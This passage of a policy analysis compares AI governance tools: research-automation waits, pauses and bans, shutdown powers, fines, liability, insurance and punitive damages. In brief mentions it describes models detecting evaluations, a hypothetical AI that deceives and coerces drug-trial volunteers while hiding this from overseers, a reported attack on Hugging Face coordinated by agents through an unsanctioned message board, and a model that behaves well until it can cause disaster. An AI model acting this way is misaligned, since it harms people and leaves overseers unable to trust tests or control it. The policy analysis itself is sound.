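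Companies would have to publish monthly reports on how they use their computing, but independent verification of those reports would not start until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. Until then the regulator could not audit them, and each developer could choose how to count its operations. The waiting period is hard to check even with good records, because it is unclear whether an engineer who asks the new model to fix a bug in training software is automating research. A legislature that wants either limit to work should start independent verification on the day the limit takes effect.

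Lifland and colleagues hope that SB 27 might provide an extra year, which they call quite optimistic. They also fear the bill will come too late, since they expect AI to match the best human AI researchers during 2027. If they are wrong about the date, the limits would hold back useful research for less benefit, so the bill needs a way to relax them as well as tighten them.

### Pauses and bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In California, a package of bills introduced on 7 December includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving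 AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), but neither the package nor the federal bill is law.

The definition of the precursor traits matters more in a ban than in any other measure, because a ban leaves the regulator no milder response. A broad definition would ban systems that people already use every day, while a narrow one would require the regulator to test whether a model meets it. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which can make the results unreliable.

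Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland therefore favors pausing now, to show China that the United States is serious, and trying to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

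Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely. If a year or two is enough, Amodei's plan could work within the existing lead. If it takes ten years, neither a waiting period nor a pause in one country is sufficient, and only an agreement with China would help. Nobody has good evidence for either figure. A short wait is therefore easier to defend, since it does less harm if Amodei is right and still gives negotiators some time if Lifland is right.

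### Objections to these powers

A recall can't retrieve files that people have already downloaded. If a developer publishes its model's weights on Monday and 10,000 people copy them by Friday, a regulator can order the developer and the main hosting sites to take the files down, but the copies will still work. A recall can't retrieve stolen weights either. The useful powers over open models are therefore the ones that apply before publication, and a regulator should have more time to examine these models than those that stay on the developer's servers.

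Mistaken orders are expensive, especially when they use stronger powers. Delaying a release by one week costs the hypothetical developer at most about $15 million, a week's revenue, and customers lose little because they don't yet depend on the model. Shutting down its existing model for 19 days would cost the developer about $42 million. If customers lost five times that amount, the total cost would be about $250 million. If each life is valued at $10 million, a disaster that kills 1,000 people costs $10 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that disaster by at least 0.15 percentage points, but the shutdown would have to lower it by at least 2.5 points. The law should therefore require much less evidence for a short delay than for a shutdown.

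David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to control, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Mowshowitz replies that the main restrictions in AB 1 and SB 27 apply only to the leading developers and would leave them worse off. That seems right for SB 27, because start-ups could keep using the newest models for research while the leaders waited. The charge is more plausible against California's recommendation of baseline standards for every AI company, because small firms would find them harder to afford. It is also fair to ask why Amodei wants a law with a wait several times longer than the one Anthropic has adopted. An innocent explanation is that waiting puts a company behind its rivals unless they wait too.

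### Who should hold the powers

A specialist regulator is best placed to require a fix or a short delay, because these decisions depend on test results. The EU gives this power to the Commission, which also investigates the company and judges its answers, so the right to appeal to an independent court is important.

A named official should be able to order a shutdown within hours, and the order should expire, perhaps after 14 days, unless a judge renews it. The official should have to give the company and the judge written reasons, even if the public can't see them. Such a rule would have made the government defend its June order before lifting it. California's choice of the Office of Emergency Services makes sense for speed, but the agency mostly deals with fires and earthquakes and would need to hire people who understand models.

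Bans and research limits are political choices about how much progress to give up for safety, so legislators should make them. SB 27 would give much of that choice to the same office, including what Mowshowitz describes as potential "absolute limits on capability advancement". Mowshowitz endorses the bill because recursive self-improvement might begin soon, but would not have endorsed a similar one a year earlier, fearing it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively. Legislators could reduce that danger by setting a range in the law, such as a wait of 30 to 90 days, and letting the office choose only within it.

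A national government would be better placed than a state to control the pace of AI development, since it can negotiate with China and apply one rule to every American company. California still has unusual influence because it is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to the governor's September order.

Congress could take that influence away. A bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would create federal rules and, for three years after enactment, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced it, according to Newsweek. If it became law on 1 July 2027, SB 27's limits on research would probably stop applying three months after they began and could not apply again until July 2030. An order to stop customers from using a dangerous model might survive, because it arguably regulates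 use rather than development.

A single federal rule would spare companies from conflicting state limits, but the draft would help safety only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the ones they replaced. The SAFE AI Act outline would instead set a federal minimum that states can exceed. For emergency powers a minimum works better, since a state that sees a danger can act even if the federal government is slow.

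### A threshold passed a week before release

Suppose that a week before release, the hypothetical developer's new model scores 54% on the hacking test, enough to reach the tier. The filters stop 92% of attempts instead of the required 95%, but the managers want to release the model anyway.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | What the authorities could do that week |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Demand documents, test the model, accept a binding promise to wait, or restrict sales in the EU |
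| California's SB 53 | In force | Remind the developer of its own framework, and take it to court after the release |
| American export controls | In force; used in June 2026 | Forbid access by foreign nationals |
| California's recommendations and AB 1 | Proposed | Suspend the release, if this is an emergency |
| SB 27 | Proposed | Allow the sale, but keep the model out of AI research for a time, if the bill covers the developer |
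| Amodei's plan | Proposed | Have outsiders test the model, and keep it from building its successor for 60 to 90 days if it is much stronger |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | Forbid the model, if it has one of the listed traits |

The EU has the best legal position, but a week is too short for a thorough evaluation. The Commission would probably ask the developer to delay the release while engineers improved the filters, and threaten to restrict the model if the developer refused. In the United States, early access under the White House order of June 2026 is voluntary, so the developer could decline to show federal officials the model.

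SB 27 might not apply. It covers companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research, including computing and staff, in the past 12 months. The developer's main training run cost only a third of that, and the rest would be hard to pay for from $800 million in revenue without help from investors. Even if the bill applied, it would allow the release, because its waiting period addresses research, not the risk of hackers among the customers.

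AB 1 would give California the power to stop the release, but filters that fall three points short are hardly an emergency when no attack has occurred. That power would be too strong for this case, and the state's disclosure law would not be enough. The most useful addition to SB 53 would therefore be an automatic delay of up to 30 days whenever a model reaches a threshold in its developer's own framework and the safeguards fall short of what that framework requires. The delay would cost this developer at most about $66 million, and the developer could end it early by fixing the filters.

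## Penalties, liability and insurance

A regulator can delay a model only if it learns of the danger in time, so laws also give companies financial reasons to be careful. A fine punishes a company for breaking a rule, even if the breach hurt nobody. Liability makes a company compensate its victims after harm. An insurer charges a more dangerous company higher premiums before any harm occurs. All three work less well as the possible disaster gets larger, because no company can pay more than it has.

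### Fines in California and the EU

According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include making a false statement about catastrophic risk and failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own safety framework. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty section doesn't mention them.

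In the EU, the Commission itself fines providers of general-purpose AI models. *Article 101* of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Refusing to hand over documents or give access to a model is enough for a fine.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
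|---|---|---|
| Maximum for the invented developer ($800 million in revenue) | $1 million per violation, or 0.125% of revenue | $24 million, or 3% of revenue |
| Maximum for a company with $50 billion in revenue | $1 million per violation | $1.5 billion |
| Who decides | A court, if the attorney general sues | The Commission; the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

(The €15 million would exceed $24 million only if a euro cost more than $1.60.)

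Suppose the invented developer releases its model with filters that stop 92% of attempts, although its framework requires 95%, and then publishes a report saying that it followed the framework. Under California law, those are two violations, with a combined maximum penalty of $2 million. Waiting a week to fix the filters could cost the developer $15 million in revenue, so a company that cared only about money would release the model and pay the penalty.

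The chance of escaping detection makes this worse. If the authorities discover one breach in four, a fine has to exceed $60 million to outweigh a gain of $15 million. Even the EU's maximum fine is below that, but the Commission can also restrict the model, which might cost the developer far more.

California considered larger penalties. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For the hypothetical developer's training run, which cost about $333 million, the maximum fines would be about $33 million and $100 million. Legislators also lowered the maximum fine in SB 53, which had been $10 million, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A penalty tied to computing cost or revenue is better than a fixed sum because it stays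 meaningful as companies grow.

### Why ordinary lawsuits don't deter a catastrophe

Lawsuits can deal with small, traceable harms. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) cites a report that Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, spent someone's money without permission. The victim of a mistake like that knows what happened and how much it cost, and the company can easily pay.

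Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only its $1 billion in assets, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and halves the risk would reduce society's expected loss by $500 million a year and the company's by $5 million. The company would therefore lose an average of $45 million a year by adopting the safeguard, even though the benefit to society exceeds the cost.

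Victims would get even the $10 million only if they won their case. In an ordinary negligence case, they have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. If a terrorist used several models, a textbook and a stolen laboratory manual to make a nerve agent, the victims would have to prove that the attack wouldn't have happened without one developer's model. They would also have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the attack, and American courts don't generally accept "not building the model" as one.

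The evidence is mostly inside the company. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let people suing over high-risk AI systems obtain documents about them. If the company refused a court's order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The EU abandoned the proposal in 2025. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that the AI Act gives authorities access to developers' documents but doesn't give it to victims. (The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does treat software as a product, so people can sue over defective software without proving negligence.)

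After an extreme disaster, there may be no working court, no solvent company and perhaps no surviving victims.

### Strict liability, compulsory insurance and shared funds

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American law already applies this rule to blasting and storing explosives. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026) proposes the same rule for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would apply when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

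The institute's bill would count harm over any 12 months as well as harm from a single event, which would partly close the gap left by California's single-incident rule. The harm to the 240 teenagers from the companion chatbot would still fall below the bill's threshold unless at least 100 of them died. A developer that published its model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from modified copies. The bill would also void contracts that make smaller companies cover a frontier developer's losses.

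The table applies four rules to the company with $1 billion in assets. It assumes that victims win half of all negligence cases and that ten equally risky companies take part in the shared fund.

| Rule | What victims can collect from $100 billion in harm | The company's expected yearly cost from its own risk |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $1 billion, or nothing | $5 million |
| Strict liability | $1 billion | $10 million |
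| Strict liability with $10 billion of compulsory insurance | $11 billion | About $110 million |
| Shared fund, with each company's liability capped at $500 million | $5 billion | $5 million |

Strict liability doubles the company's expected cost, but the cost is still only 1% of society's loss. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that strict liability is also easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a very technical field. He adds that it rewards companies for inventing new safety methods, whereas negligence law only requires them to use established ones.

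Critics worry that strict liability would discourage useful innovation. Weil replies that it discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise benefits the developer doesn't capture. This reply is persuasive if courts measure harm accurately. If they often blame a model for harm that would have happened anyway, developers will also drop useful projects.

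Compulsory insurance does best in the table because it brings in someone who can pay more than the company can. An insurer with a 1% chance each year of having to pay $10 billion needs to charge at least $100 million a year. The company could still lose its own $1 billion, which adds an expected loss of $10 million a year. The safeguard that costs $50 million and halves the risk now saves the company about $55 million, so the company has a reason to buy it. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company could not release a model if it could find neither affordable insurance nor investors willing to put up enough of their own money.

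Insurance against AI catastrophes is hard to price because there are no past claims to work from, whereas car insurers have millions. If one underwriter puts the yearly risk at 0.1% and another at 10%, their minimum premiums for $10 billion of cover are $10 million and $1 billion. The low premium would barely deter anyone, and the high one exceeds the hypothetical developer's annual revenue. Insurers also won't lower a premium for a safeguard unless they know it works, so they depend on the same outside assessors as regulators.

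Insurers may prefer not to cover catastrophic risks from frontier models. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies cover ordinary businesses, and a frontier developer might still find specialist insurance. But a law that requires cover nobody sells would in effect ban developers from releasing models until insurers chose to offer it. A legislature should start by requiring an amount of cover the market can provide and raise it on a published schedule.

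Under the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear reactor operators buy their own insurance, and after a larger accident they all contribute to a shared fund. The act caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims benefit from quick payment. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the harm can exceed the cap, in which case victims or taxpayers have to bear the rest.

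In the table, the fund pays victims five times as much as strict liability alone, but halves the company's financial incentive to be careful. Each company pays $500 million whether it or a rival caused the disaster. The nine rivals' risks add $45 million to its expected yearly cost, though, which gives it a reason to press them to improve. The cap also subsidizes companies, mostly rich ones. A developer with $1 trillion in assets and the same 1% risk would expect to pay $1 billion a year without the cap but only $5 million for its own risk with it.

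Kierans and colleagues would cap the liability of companies that earn a federal safety certificate, to encourage them to adopt strict standards voluntarily. Weil objects that a certificate can't replace the developer's own caution, because nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, whereas regulators do know how to make a reactor safe. Weil has the better argument for now. A legislature could still create a fund to compensate victims quickly, and leave the company that caused the disaster liable for the remaining damages, up to what it can pay.

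### Punitive damages for near misses

If a company couldn't pay for a catastrophe, a court could make it pay for that risk when it causes a smaller accident. Weil would do this with punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation. In his example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug then causes 100 of them $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total.

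Suppose a jury finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also discusses diverting part of such awards into an AI safety fund, which would avoid giving a few victims 200 times their losses.

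American courts would probably not award these punitive damages today. They generally require malice or recklessness and are reluctant to let punitive damages reach a high multiple of the compensation. Weil thinks state courts could change this, but that legislation would work better because companies would know the rule in advance.

The jury's estimate is a bigger problem, because experts could give it very different figures for the risk. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the kind of near miss that Weil has in mind. METR's follow-up investigation found that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack and about 700 had carried it out, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Suppose the clean-up cost $2 million. An expert who thought such an escape had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would support punitive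 damages of $10 million, while one who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 would support $1 billion.

Weil answers that regulators also have to estimate such risks, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. That is true, but a regulator can order another test on the basis of a rough estimate, whereas a jury has to turn the estimate into a sum of money. The sum may also be too large to collect. The $2 billion in the drug example is twice the assets of the company in the table.

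The method also works only if near misses reach court. If only one in ten deployments that carry the 0.2% risk leads to a lawsuit, the developer can expect to pay $200 million per deployment instead of $2 billion. A private settlement also keeps the case from a jury. Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that punitive damages won't deter dangers that are unlikely to give any warning. A model that behaved well until it could cause a disaster would be one example.

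### Published standards and audits as evidence

Courts can also make negligence easier to prove by looking at published safety standards. In a 1932 case, an American court found that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, although most tugboats didn't, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo at risk. Kierans and colleagues infer that courts may treat voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care, even when most of the industry ignores them. For example, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests having a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk.

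They also suggest that many developers without such a plan may already be breaching their duty. This goes rather far, since the agency tells companies to apply its framework as best suits their needs. Victims would also have to show that the missing plan caused the harm. They would face the same problem if the hypothetical developer released its model with 92% filters. Its own framework would be good evidence of carelessness, but the developer could argue that the attacker would have got past the 95% filters too.

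SB 53 leaves existing rights to sue in place, so victims who sue may be able to use the frameworks it makes companies publish. But a company that expects this has another reason to promise very little in its framework.

As first proposed, California's SB 813 would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm from certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The version that Newsom signed in September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates no liability merely for failing to meet a standard, and says that an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This treatment of audits is much better than immunity, because a jury can give credit for a thorough audit and ignore a poor one.

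### Bills that would widen or limit liability

SB 53 gives victims of a catastrophe no new right to sue. Winshell reports that legislators traded away both liability and safety provisions before it passed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House now favours lawsuits over new rules as a way to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt American law covers agents that act against instructions. Weil (2026) likewise argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that the law has to change before AI companies will be held responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Relying on lawsuits without changing the law would give the company in the example a $5 million incentive to prevent an expected loss of $1 billion.

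Several federal proposals would widen liability:

- The AI LEAD Act, from September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, so that people could sue when one harms them, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). The grounds include defective design and failure to warn.
- The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains.
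- A bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under both civil and criminal law, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

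The bill on hacking fits the Hugging Face case most closely. Product liability fits catastrophes less well, because victims have to prove a defect. If a model gives accurate instructions for making a nerve agent, it has functioned properly as a knowledgeable assistant, and lawyers would argue over whether its weak safeguards were a defect. Trahan's proposal matters because the victims of an attack have usually bought nothing from the developer.

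Other bills would limit liability. An unsuccessful Illinois bill of February 2026 would have done so for developers that published safety documents. Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would create a federal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Whether victims would benefit depends on which claims under state law the bill would still allow.

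American liability law would have little effect on a foreign developer with no assets in the United States unless its home country agreed to enforce the judgments. Governments are often immune from lawsuits too, and officials respond more to politics than to damages. For companies a legislature can reach, the best combination is probably strict liability for catastrophic harm and compulsory insurance up to the amount of coverage insurers will sell. Above that amount, a developer has little financial reason to reduce the risk further, so the law has to rely on safety requirements and the power to stop a model.
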